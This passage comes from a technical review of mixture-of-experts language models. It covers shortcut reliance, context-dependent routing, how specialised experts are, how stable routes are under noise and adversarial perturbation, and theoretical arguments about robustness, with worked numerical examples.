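| GPT-2 large | Decoder | 70.8% | 77.4% |

The two sizes of GPT-2 differ by almost 10 points, much more than GPT-2 large differs from BERT-large. Size and pretraining could therefore explain gaps that seem to come from architecture. All eight models also use attention, so the comparison can't show what would happen without it.

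There is one comparison with a learner that lacks attention, on tables of numbers rather than text. *Entangled by Design* (2026) studies inputs that mix a causal part, $C$, with a misleading part, $S$. In ridge regression, a standard linear method, the relative reliance on $S$ depends on the ratio of the two parts' correlations with the answer. A simple case shows why. If $C$ and $S$ are single features on the same scale and uncorrelated with each other, ridge regression gives them weights of

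$$w_C=\frac{\rho_C}{1+\lambda},\qquad w_S=\frac{\rho_S}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\rho_C$ and $\rho_S$ are their correlations with the answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, the misleading feature gets half the weight of the causal one, whatever the penalty. TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, followed the predicted pattern almost as closely as the linear method did, with correlations of 0.979 and 0.997 between prediction and measurement. Altering the examples to break the link between $S$ and the answer removed almost all of TabPFN's reliance on it.

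A learner without attention can therefore pick up the same shortcut to a similar degree, and changing the data can remove the shortcut even if the architecture stays the same. None of the studies discussed here compares language models trained with and without attention on the same biased text, so attention could still make a smaller contribution.

### Token identity and context in routing

A router's effect on shortcuts depends on what it responds to. If it responds mainly to a token's identity, it will send a shortcut word to much the same experts in every sentence, whereas a router that responds to meaning in context can send the word to different experts when its role in the sentence changes.

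Early evidence suggested that routing depends more on a token's identity than on its context. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that most tokens went to a few fixed experts regardless of context, and that this assignment settled early in training. But Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, point out that the *OpenMoE* analysis pooled each token's routes over a whole dataset and showed only a single layer. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) found that context did affect routing. The effect was stronger in encoder layers than in decoder layers, and it increased with the number of experts.

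Hayashi and colleagues analyzed each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately. The model routes each token to 8 of 256 experts. They had it write 851 versions of a sorting program and compared the routes at matching positions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two routes share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two routes that share four of their eight experts score 4/12, or 0.33, and random routes score about 0.016. The table covers pairs of programs that compile to different code.

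| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

In the first layer, routing depends mostly on the token's identity. In the middle layers, the same token's routes overlap less, and different tokens in similar contexts share more experts. As the contexts of two programs diverged from a common beginning, the routing similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.58 just after the split to 0.29 after 200 steps. These figures come from a single prompt about sorting, so the contexts were much more alike than those in ordinary text.

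In the same model, the router follows linear attention in 30 layers and full attention in 10. Hayashi and colleagues found that routing varied with depth, but they found no significant difference between the two kinds of layer.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, asked which information can reach the router at all. Router scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so the vector splits exactly into two perpendicular parts:

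$$h=h_{\text{visible}}+h_{\text{blind}},\qquad W_rh_{\text{blind}}=0$$

If the vector entering the router has 2,048 entries and the layer has 128 experts, at most 128 dimensions of the vector can affect the router's choice. Changes confined to the other dimensions can't change which experts are chosen at that layer, although the chosen experts still process those dimensions.

In six MoE models, the blind part held most of the information about token identity, language and position at every layer. The visible part held almost none of it in the middle layers, but more in the earliest and final ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons passed through different sequences of experts depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in code. In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens that passed through the same sequence of experts in the middle layers often had related meanings in English,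 Chinese and Spanish.

The blind part is still relevant to routing. It predicted the top expert at the same layer about 67% of the time, because the two parts tend to vary together, and it predicted the next layer's choice better than the visible part did. Hayashi and colleagues also cite a study that recovered 91% of input tokens from their routes alone, so a token's route can identify the word even if the middle routers mostly respond to something else.

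Two smaller demonstrations also suggest that routing depends on context and meaning. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), only 14% of the first-layer experts for the word "bank" were shared between a phrase about a river and one about finance, though this was one word in a purpose-built model. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often sent words expressing doubt about its current approach, such as "probably" and "attempt", to the same small set of experts.

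Early routing may matter most for shortcuts like the actor's name. In GPT-2, the first feed-forward layer supplied many of the features that the late attention heads used. In an MoE, routing depends most on token identity at the corresponding layer, so the router would probably send a shortcut name to nearly the same experts in every review. Neither Eshuijs and colleagues nor the routing studies traced such a circuit in an MoE.

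### Whether experts can contain a shortcut

One argument for MoE models is that experts can isolate domains. If a model routes film reviews and medical texts to different experts, a shortcut learned from the reviews should do less harm to its performance on medical texts. Separating domains might also preserve knowledge that a dense model would overwrite with whatever rule works for most of its data.

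Specialisation could just as well strengthen a shortcut as weaken it, by concentrating the examples in one expert. If a router assigned whole reviews to experts, and sent one expert an eighth of the 24,862 film reviews, including all 72 with an inserted name, those 72 would make up 2.3% of that expert's training data instead of 0.3%. In GPT-2, raising the share to 1% was enough to make the model rely almost completely on the name. Real routers work token by token and layer by layer, so this example exaggerates the effect.

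Experts in trained models do not divide neatly by domain. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes that the MoE model Mixtral showed limited specialisation by domain, while OLMoE showed clearer patterns. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B in more detail using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use, then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

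An expert for a single domain would draw its features from one cluster, and random assignment would give about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in GPT-OSS-20B. One expert, for instance, responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices. Experts are thus more coherent than chance but cover many unrelated subjects. A list of each expert's most common tokens also predicted routing poorly in GPT-OSS-20B, with a score of 0.30 compared with 0.49 for descriptions based on the features. (Always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.26.)

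Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing over small batches may also send similar tokens to different experts, as with the page of program code described earlier. Lasy and colleagues also cite work in which a model kept most of its ability to write code after half of its experts were removed, so some isolation still seems possible. But an expert that matters for code can have many other roles, so a shortcut stored in it could still affect other subjects.

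Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, try to create useful specialisation deliberately. They place several experts in the final layer of BERT, each of which predicts the label on its own:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k\pi_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of expert $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its weight from the router. Ideally, different experts will rely on different features. This fails if the router always uses equal weights or the same few experts, so a training penalty pushes it to weight the experts differently for different inputs.

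At test time, the method combines the experts' predictions pessimistically, in case the features that worked in training no longer do. A simple rule of this kind scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is called entailment. Two experts give entailment probabilities of 95% and 90%, and a third gives it 2%. Most weighted averages would choose entailment, but the pessimistic rule scores it 2% and the alternative 5%, so it chooses the alternative. A single expert can therefore overturn a shortcut that the others share, but it can also overturn a correct answer.

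Honda and colleagues report significantly better accuracy when shortcuts stop working. But their design differs greatly from a sparse MoE language model. All the experts receive the same vector from one shared encoder and contribute to the prediction, and the method also includes the special penalty and the cautious combination. Its success shows that experts can help against shortcuts under these conditions, but not that ordinary top-k routing does.

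None of the studies discussed here isolates routing as a cause of shortcut reliance. Comparing MoE and dense models on SNLI-hard, a test that leaves out examples a simple shortcut can solve, does not separate the router's effect from other differences between the models. Yoon and colleagues come closer by keeping the model and token fixed while replacing the token's usual experts at one layer with others from the router's 32 highest-scoring candidates. They then measure the probability of the next token in a correct solution. The same intervention on a shortcut word, with the weights and the rest of the text unchanged, could show whether the word's routing affects how much the model relies on it. Testing whether routing makes a model learn more shortcuts would also require training matched MoE and dense models on the same biased data.

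## When a small change sends a token to different experts

When a tiny change in a token's vector swaps one expert for another, the output of a top-k layer jumps by an amount that depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ. For example, suppose a layer runs two experts per token, and three of its experts have scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00 for one token and would output 3, 5 and −4. The first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer outputs 3.54. If the second and third scores swap values, the third expert runs instead of the second, with the same weight, and the layer's output drops to 1.10, although no score has changed by more than 0.01.

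The jump doesn't vanish as the two scores get closer. If expert $a$ leaves the route and expert $b$ replaces it at an exact tie, the size of the jump is

$$\Delta y=g_a\bigl(E_b(x)-E_a(x)\bigr)$$

where $g_a$ is the weight of the departing expert and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two experts' outputs. The other experts in the route have the same weights on both sides of the tie, so they drop out. In the example, the jump is 0.27 × (−9), or about −2.4. If the third expert's output were 4.9 instead of −4, the jump would be only 0.03.

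The lowest-ranked expert selected for a token has the lowest of the $k$ weights, which can't exceed $1/k$ because the weights sum to at most 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight experts per token, so replacing the lowest-ranked one at a tie changes the layer's output by at most an eighth of the difference between the two experts' outputs. With top-1 routing and a weight of 1, the replacement changes the layer's output by the whole difference.

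### The distance to a routing boundary

A token with a large enough margin is safe from such a switch. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *ReMoE*, prove a simple condition for this, as part of a method that makes consecutive tokens reuse the same experts on devices with little memory. Let $p_{(k)}$ be the lowest routing probability inside the route and $p_{(k+1)}$ the highest one outside it. The route can't change if every expert's new probability $p_i'$ satisfies

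$$|p_i'-p_i|<\tfrac12\bigl(p_{(k)}-p_{(k+1)}\bigr)$$

For example, if four experts have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.14 and the top two run, the margin between the second and third is 0.04. If every probability changes by less than 0.02, the second stays above 0.23 and the third stays below it, so the same two experts run. Larger changes may or may not alter the route. If the second and third probabilities both rise by 0.03, for instance, their order stays the same.

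The same argument works for scores, and with a linear router it gives an exact distance. If $w_i$ is the row of the router's matrix that produces expert $i$'s score $s_i$, the nearest routing boundary lies at a distance of

$$r=\min_{i\in S,\ j\notin S}\frac{s_i-s_j}{\|w_i-w_j\|}$$

from the token's vector, where $S$ is the current route. With a score margin of 0.1 and router vectors that are 2 apart, the distance is 0.05.

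The direction of a change matters as much as its size. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector's component in any given direction is typically about 1/45 of the vector's length. Random noise therefore has to be about 45 times as large as a change aimed straight at the routing boundary to have the same effect, so a router that is robust to noise may still be easy to attack.

### The slope near a tie in a smooth mixture

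Puigcerver and colleagues avoid the jump by analysing a smooth mixture, in which every expert runs and the router only sets the weights $p_i(x)$ with a softmax. Their first lemma bounds its Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$L\le\max_i L_i+\sup_x\Bigl\|\sum_i p_i(x)\,E_i(x)\,\bigl(w_i-\bar w(x)\bigr)\Bigr\|,\qquad \bar w(x)=\sum_j p_j(x)\,w_j$$

Here $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of expert $i$. The first term accounts for the sensitivity of the experts, and the second for the router shifting weight between them as the input changes.

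With two experts, the expression inside the second term simplifies to

$$p_1p_2\,\bigl(E_1(x)-E_2(x)\bigr)\,(w_1-w_2)$$

and at a tie, where both weights are 1/2, it becomes $\tfrac14(E_1-E_2)(w_1-w_2)$. If the experts output 5 and −4 and their router vectors are 2 apart, the router adds a slope of 4.5 at the tie. The added slope is 1.6 when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.2 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. If the experts output 5 and 4.9, it is only 0.05 even at the tie. A tie is harmless when the two experts agree.

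Puigcerver and colleagues note that a larger $x$ usually puts nearly all the weight on one expert, so the router's term doesn't simply grow with the size of the input. But along the boundary, the two experts' scores stay tied however large $x$ is. If the difference between their outputs keeps growing with $x$ there, the bound is infinite. Like the bounds on attention, this one is finite only if something limits the size of the input, such as a normalisation layer.

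The smooth mixture approaches top-1 routing as the router puts more weight on its top-scoring expert. Multiplying both router vectors by 100 raises the slope at the tie from 4.5 to 450 and narrows the switch between experts to a hundredth of its former range, but the total change is still the difference between the two experts' outputs. In a top-k layer, the weights shift smoothly among the selected experts, and the output jumps when the selection changes.

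### How stable routes are under noise

Li and Wicker measured how often routes change in practice in three MoE language models that they had fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. They added Gaussian noise to the tokens' vectors and computed the Jaccard similarity between the routes with and without the noise. The table gives the results for the models' ordinary routers.

| Noise level | Qwen1.5-MoE (4 of 60 experts) | Granite-MoE (8 of 40) | DeepSeek-MoE (6 of 64) |
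|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| 0.002 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.918 |
| 0.005 | 0.614 | 0.650 | 0.712 |
| 0.010 | 0.532 | 0.422 | 0.624 |

Jaccard similarity makes the changes look larger than they are. When one of eight experts changes, the similarity falls to 7/9, or 0.78. The figures in the last row mean that roughly 31% of the chosen experts changed in Qwen1.5-MoE, 41% in Granite-MoE and 23% in DeepSeek-MoE.

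Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026) found in *L2R* that a standard router was much more stable, at an apparently higher noise level. They trained a model with the OLMoE design, which runs 8 of 64 experts, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average similarity was 0.968, and the highest-scoring expert stayed the same for 97.4% of tokens. If each changed route lost only one expert, about 14% of routes changed.

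The two noise scales are defined differently, however. Li and Wicker set the standard deviation of the noise in each entry to the noise level times the average length of a token's whole vector. Every entry receives this noise, so by their formula a level of 0.01 adds a noise vector about 45% as long as the original when the vector has 2,048 entries. Even the lowest level, 0.001, adds about 4.5%. Their description of the noise as minimal hardly fits the last two rows of the table.

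Yang and colleagues used 0.02 as the standard deviation itself. If the entries of the router's input have a typical size of 1, as they do after RMSNorm with a scale of 1, the length of this noise is about 2% of the input's length. The two results are then compatible, with a similarity of about 0.97 at 2% noise and 0.94 to 0.96 at 4.5%.

Other differences also make the comparison rough:

- Yang and colleagues added noise directly to the router's input. Li and Wicker added it before the attention step, which mixes in the noise from other tokens before the router runs.
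- Li and Wicker's averages cover only ten layers in each model, which they picked for being especially sensitive to noise. A typical layer is probably more stable.
- Li and Wicker started from released models. Yang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on 10 billion tokens, about 0.25% of the full OLMoE data, and its routing might change with more training.

Yang and colleagues' results also support the link between margins and stability. They tried a router that scores experts in only two dimensions. With ordinary dot-product scores, the average gap between the top two experts' scores was 0.01, and noise left the top expert unchanged for only 67% of tokens. With a scoring rule that limits the influence of a vector's length, the gap was 0.18 and the top expert stayed the same for 98% of tokens. This gap is the relevant margin for whether the top expert changes, though it isn't the routing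 margin of a top-8 router.

### Which layers are least stable

Li and Wicker found the least stable routing in layers 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31 of Granite-MoE, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. They suggest, but didn't test, that the first layers are fragile because they work on raw token vectors, and that the others mark transitions between stages of processing.

Instability in the first layers may matter less for changes to text than for numerical noise, because changing text changes whole tokens. Hayashi and colleagues found that different tokens shared few experts in the first layer of another model, so a typo that produces different tokens may well change the route there even if numerical noise would not. Neither noise experiment altered any text.

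Li and Wicker also disturbed one layer at a time, so their results don't include any build-up of errors across layers. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, the thesis that preceded their paper, Li (2025) argues that a single routing error in an early layer can corrupt a token's vector and cause a chain of failures in later layers. If 14% of routes changed independently at each of OLMoE's 16 layers, more than 90% of tokens would have a changed route in at least one layer. But each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, so replacing one expert changes only part of what the next layer receives. Measurements are needed to show whether the errors grow or shrink across layers.

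### Whether a changed route changes the answer

Puigcerver and colleagues recorded routes during attacks on V-MoE, an image classifier. It divides a picture into patches, and every second layer runs 2 of 32 experts for each patch. The attacks altered the pixels slightly to make the classifier fail. They measured the change in routing as one minus the average Jaccard similarity between the routes with and without the attack. In the first layer with experts, the change reached nearly 0.2 under a standard attack with 40 gradient steps, and about 0.5 under a stronger attack with 100 steps. With two experts per route, a value of 0.5 means that the attack replaced between 38% and 50% of the chosen experts, depending on whether patches mostly lost one expert or both.

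V-MoE nevertheless stayed more accurate than a dense model with the same backbone. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a routing boundary produce similar outputs, which would keep the jumps in output small. The experts can't be interchangeable everywhere, because V-MoE would then be no more accurate than the dense model on ordinary images. Puigcerver and colleagues also tried attacks that pushed the router to overload some experts, which can make a layer skip patches, but this gave the attacker no significant advantage.

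Redundancy between experts is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The second expert in a route may have so little weight that replacing it hardly matters, even if its replacement does something quite different. The changes in routing may also have lowered V-MoE's accuracy while still leaving it ahead. To separate these possibilities, one could run the attacked images through the model while forcing each patch to keep its original route. If accuracy recovered, the changes in routing had been lowering it.

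The attacks may also have missed the most damaging routing changes. They relied on gradients, which describe how the loss changes while the current experts stay in place, not what an inactive expert would output. The attacks therefore crossed routing boundaries largely by accident. A search for boundaries between experts whose outputs differ might do more damage.

### Comparing a route with its alternatives

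Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of routes directly in language models. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 100 difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and kept one correct solution to each. At each token of a solution, they tried 32 alternatives to the final layer's route and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token under each one. To create an alternative, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and took the new top eight, so every route used the same amount of computation.

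They sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes. "Confident" tokens averaged above 90%, "ambiguous" ones between 50% and 90%, and "fragile" ones 50% or less.

| Group | Share of tokens | Standard route was best of 33 | Probability, standard route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
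| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For most tokens, the choice of route barely matters. Nearly four-fifths of the tokens fell in the confident group. Alternative routes do well in that group by definition, but its size is an empirical result, and it agrees with the redundancy that Puigcerver and colleagues proposed for image models. On the fragile tokens, however, the best route raised the probability of the correct next token by 20.4 percentage points, and the router almost never selected it.

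The pattern held in other models and on other problems. On fragile tokens, the gap between the standard and best routes was 11.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With Qwen3 on two other mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was between 19 and 21 points.

The gap was smaller in earlier layers of Qwen3, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle one. Yoon and colleagues point out that no later router can correct a bad route in the final layer. These figures suggest that later layers offset part of the effect of an early change, which is evidence against a chain of failures. But they changed only one layer at a time, so the effects of changes in several layers could still add up.

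### How much better the best route really is

Picking the best of 33 routes after seeing the results inflates the gap. If all 33 routes were equally good on average, but their probabilities for any given token varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best route for that token would typically be about 21 points above the average. The gap of 20.4 points therefore shows that the route matters on fragile tokens, but not that the router could have predicted which route would be best.

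The figure of 0.8% also overstates how poorly the standard route does. The standard route was the best of 33 less often than a random route would be (about 3% of the time), but it ranked in the top ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with 30.3% by chance. It may sit in the middle of the sample, because it consists of the highest-scoring experts and the alternatives depart from it in various directions. The best and worst results would then usually be among the alternatives. On fragile tokens, the standard route's probability was also close to the average of the alternatives. The router's preferences there seem to carry little information, but they aren't systematically wrong.

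A higher probability for the next token is also not always an improvement. If a solution could continue equally well with "Only" or "Just", a route that favours the word in the recorded solution gets a better score without making the solution any better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the recorded token may itself have been a lucky choice, so their measure may overstate the room for improvement.

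### The blind spot in training

Yoon and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call a counterfactual blind spot, meaning that the prediction loss gives no direct signal about how well experts would have processed a token that wasn't sent to them.

The load-balancing loss does affect the scores of those experts, but it doesn't supply the missing signal. Its gradient with respect to expert $i$'s score for one token is

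$$\frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_i\Bigl(f_i-\sum_j p_jf_j\Bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the loss, $N$ the number of experts, $T$ the number of tokens in the batch, $p_i$ the router's probability for expert $i$, and $f_i$ the share of the batch's routing that goes to expert $i$. The formula contains neither the experts' outputs nor the prediction loss. Two tokens with the same routing probabilities get exactly the same adjustment, even if expert $i$ would help with one and ruin the prediction for the other.

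The blind spot could also explain why routing tends to settle early in training, because once the router has formed a pattern, nothing directly points it to a better route. This does little harm on easy tokens, since many routes work for them.

The blind spot certainly exists, because it follows from the gradients, but it is less clear how much of the pattern it explains. Similar tokens on the other side of a routing boundary do run the other experts, and the router can learn something from them indirectly because it applies the same linear map to every token. Fragile tokens may also be hard to predict no matter which experts run.

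As a partial test, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the final layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. For each hard token, they sampled alternative routes, ran them, and trained the router toward the best one if it beat the current route. On 90 competition problems, this slightly raised the chance of finding a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts, for most of the limits they tried. They present the result as evidence that the router can learn to choose better routes, not as a practical method.

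The detailed results are mixed. When Yoon and colleagues applied the new router to the original model's solutions, its route was the best of 33 for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the next token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best route widened from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The new router also changes which tokens count as fragile, so the groups aren't quite the same. Yoon and colleagues suggest training a model from the start with some comparison of alternative routes, which would be a stronger test of the explanation, but they haven't done this.

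### From alternative routes to small input changes

These experiments show that a different route can change a language model's prediction, but they don't show that a small change in the input will alter the route enough to do so. The random noise that Yoon and colleagues added to the scores can replace several experts at once, including some with high weights. A small change in the input mostly replaces experts that were only just selected, which have the lowest weights in the route, so it probably affects the prediction less than switching between the routes they sampled.

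Two measurements would connect these results, but none of the studies discussed here reports either for language models. The first is the routing margin on fragile tokens. If margins are narrow where the route matters most, small changes could be a real problem. The second is the effect of replacing only the lowest-ranked selected expert with the highest-ranked unselected one, which would show whether experts with adjacent ranks produce similar outputs.

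Even a rare effect could matter in a long answer. If 6.9% of tokens are fragile, a 1,000-token solution contains about 69 of them, and a different word at any of them becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Many of these changes would harmlessly alter the wording, but some could change how the rest of the solution proceeds.

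## Why sparse experts could resist noise better than a dense layer

Routing creates boundaries where a layer's output can jump, but it also gives each expert fewer patterns to fit than a dense layer has. In theory, an expert may therefore need smaller weights, which would make it less sensitive to input changes. It could also ignore noise in features that matter only to other experts. The main proofs of both effects use linear models and assume that each input already goes to the right expert.

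### Experts with separate data

Puigcerver and colleagues compare one linear model fitted to a whole dataset with $E$ linear experts, each fitted to its own fixed share of the data. They fit every model by least squares and choose the shortest weight vector when several fit equally well.

Suppose there are four groups of inputs, each lying along its own axis, and the target is always the input's coordinate on that axis. The dense model needs the weights (1, 1, 1, 1). Its Lipschitz constant is the length of this vector, which is 2. Each expert needs only one weight of 1, with the rest zero, so its constant is 1. If noise adds 0.05 to every coordinate, the dense model's output moves by 0.2 and the expert's by 0.05.

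More generally, if the experts' data lie in orthogonal subspaces, the squared length of the dense weights is the sum of the experts' squared lengths. With $E$ experts of equal length, each expert's constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of $\sqrt E$. Puigcerver and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to data that are only roughly orthogonal:

$$\|w^*\|^2\ge\sum_{i=1}^{E}\Bigl(\|w_i^*\|-\epsilon_1\|X^\top y\|-\epsilon_2\sum_{j\ne i}\|X_j^\top y_j\|\Bigr)_+^2$$

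Here $w^*$ and $w_i^*$ are the weights of the dense model and of expert $i$. $X$ and $y$ are all the inputs and targets, and $X_j$ and $y_j$ are those of expert $j$. The number $\epsilon_1$ measures how badly a set of orthogonal subspaces fits the experts' data, $\epsilon_2$ measures how much the data of different experts overlap, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. As the overlap grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

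The same paper gives a case in which the advantage reverses. Two experts have the same targets, but the inputs of one are the exact negatives of the other's. The dense weights are then zero, so the dense model has the smaller Lipschitz constant.

However, the dense model is smooth here only because it predicts zero everywhere. No linear model can give the same non-zero output for $x$ and $-x$, so the least-squares fit has zero weights, while both experts fit their data. If the inputs were almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.99, the dense model could fit both groups, but its weight vector would have to be about 14 times as long as an expert's.

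An expert can't be steeper than a dense linear model that fits all the data exactly, because the dense weights also fit the expert's share of the data, and the expert uses the weights with the smallest norm that fit that share. Noisy targets could more realistically make the expert steeper, since an expert with a tenth of the data may fit the noise and end up with larger weights than the dense model.

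Puigcerver and colleagues also prove a theorem that allows the experts' data to overlap, provided the experts have to learn sufficiently different functions. The theorem still requires the inputs to differ between experts, because if every expert has the same number of inputs with the same covariance, the dense weights are the average of the experts' weights and so can't be longer than the longest of them.

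Both theorems cover only the slope within each expert, but the router can add to the slope of the whole MoE wherever neighbouring experts disagree, as explained in the previous section.

### Model size and smoothness

Theorem 1 fits a more general result about model size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy data too closely. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters trains on $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2$, and the training error is below $\sigma^2$ by $\epsilon$. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

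$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

With a million examples in 100 dimensions, the square root is 10 for a million parameters and 1 for 100 million.

The proof starts from the fact that a smooth function of high-dimensional inputs takes almost the same value nearly everywhere. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

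The bound depends on the total number of parameters, not on how many process each input. An MoE with $E$ linear experts has $E$ times as many parameters as one linear model, so its lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt E$, the same factor as in Theorem 1. Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that MoE models can achieve the improvement that the bound permits. But a large model can still be very steep, because a smaller lower bound allows smoothness without guaranteeing it.

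It is doubtful that the law applies to language models:

- Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average with high probability. This holds for Gaussian data, but nobody has established it for text. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and gets a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For the model with a million parameters, the square root falls from 10 to 1.
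- The model must fit its training data more closely than the noise allows, which amounts to memorising some of the noise. Language models usually see far more tokens than they have parameters. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 5 trillion tokens.
- A top-k layer generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a lower bound on the constant tells us nothing about it.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, address the last problem by measuring the average distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. They prove that if a classifier fits noisy labels too closely, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, apart from a term that is small in high dimensions. The theorem allows discontinuous functions if the set of possible models is finite, as it is when computers store weights with limited precision. It still assumes isoperimetry.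 von Berg and colleagues suggest that it may help explain large language models, which they describe as able to fit their training data almost perfectly. That is more plausible for fine-tuning on a small dataset than for pretraining.

### Routing as a noise filter

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) makes the second argument, which doesn't depend on extra capacity because the dense model and the MoE have the same total number of parameters. The paper divides the input features into $k$ blocks. Each input has a signal in only one block, but Gaussian noise affects every feature, and the target depends only on the clean signal. The dense model is a single linear model that reads all the blocks. The MoE has one linear expert per block, which reads only that block and always receives the inputs whose signal is there.

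Their Theorem 4.2 gives the expected squared error of the best linear estimators of each kind:

$$R_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_i p_i\sigma^2\beta_i^\top\Sigma_i(\Sigma_i+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\beta_i,\qquad R_{\text{dense}}=\sum_i p_i\sigma^2\beta_i^\top\Sigma_i(p_i\Sigma_i+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\beta_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the signal is in block $i$, $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of that signal, $\beta_i$ holds the true coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The formulas differ only in the extra $p_i$ inside the dense one. Since $p_i$ is at most 1, the dense error is at least as large as the sparse error.

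Take four equally likely blocks with one feature each, a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and true coefficients of 1. The dense model has an error of 0.5 and the routed one has an error of 0.2:

| | Dense | Routed |
|---|---|---|
| Best coefficient | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Error from shrinking the signal | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Error from noise in the relevant block | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Error from noise in the other blocks | 0.19 | 0 |
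| Total | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The dense model has to use small coefficients, which also weaken the signal, because each coefficient lets in noise on every input but is useful on only a quarter of them. With a coefficient of 0.8 on every feature, its error would be 0.68. The gap between the dense and routed errors grows with the number of blocks. With 16 blocks, the dense error is 0.8 and the routed error is still 0.2. Without noise, both errors are zero.

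Theorem 4.3 covers noise that becomes stronger after training. If the noise variance in the example rises from 0.25 to 1, the dense error increases to 1.25 and the routed error to 0.68. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Sun and colleagues state that stronger noise favours the routed model whenever the signal variance is more than four times the training noise, but this condition isn't sufficient when there are many blocks. With 100 blocks, a signal variance of 1 and training noise of 0.2, raising the noise to 2.2 gives errors of 1.41 for the dense model and 1.56 for the routed one, both worse than predicting zero. The dense model has the lower error because, with this many blocks, its coefficients are so small that they pass little noise to the output.

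The larger weakness of the comparison is that the dense model is linear. A nonlinear dense network could estimate which block contains the signal and damp the others, much as a router does. Sun and colleagues tested two-layer networks with ReLU activations on synthetic data with separate blocks, and again gave the MoE the correct routes. Under slight noise, the MoE averaged 76.7% accuracy over four runs and the dense network 75.1%. The MoE was more accurate in every run, but the margin was small given that it had the correct routes.

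### When the router picks the wrong expert

The right expert can be hard to find in the same conditions that make noise filtering useful. In the four-block example, the best possible router chooses the block whose feature is furthest from zero. It picks the right block only about 57% of the time, because noise in one of the other three features often exceeds a weak signal. With the same experts, this router raises the MoE's error from 0.20 to about 0.45, close to the dense model's 0.50. Larger blocks would make routing much easier, since a router could combine evidence from many features.

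Sun and colleagues prove that a router can learn to perform almost as well as the best possible router, given enough examples labelled with the correct block. But even the best possible router may make many mistakes, as it does here. Their router also compares the variances of the features, which requires quadratic scores. The usual linear router can't treat signals of +2 and −2 alike, because a score that rises with one falls with the other.

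Their Theorem 4.4 covers a more harmful mistake. An input contains the signal for expert $i$, but someone adds a stronger signal from block $j$, so the router sends the input to expert $j$. That expert can't detect the original signal and responds strongly to the added one, while the dense model still detects both.

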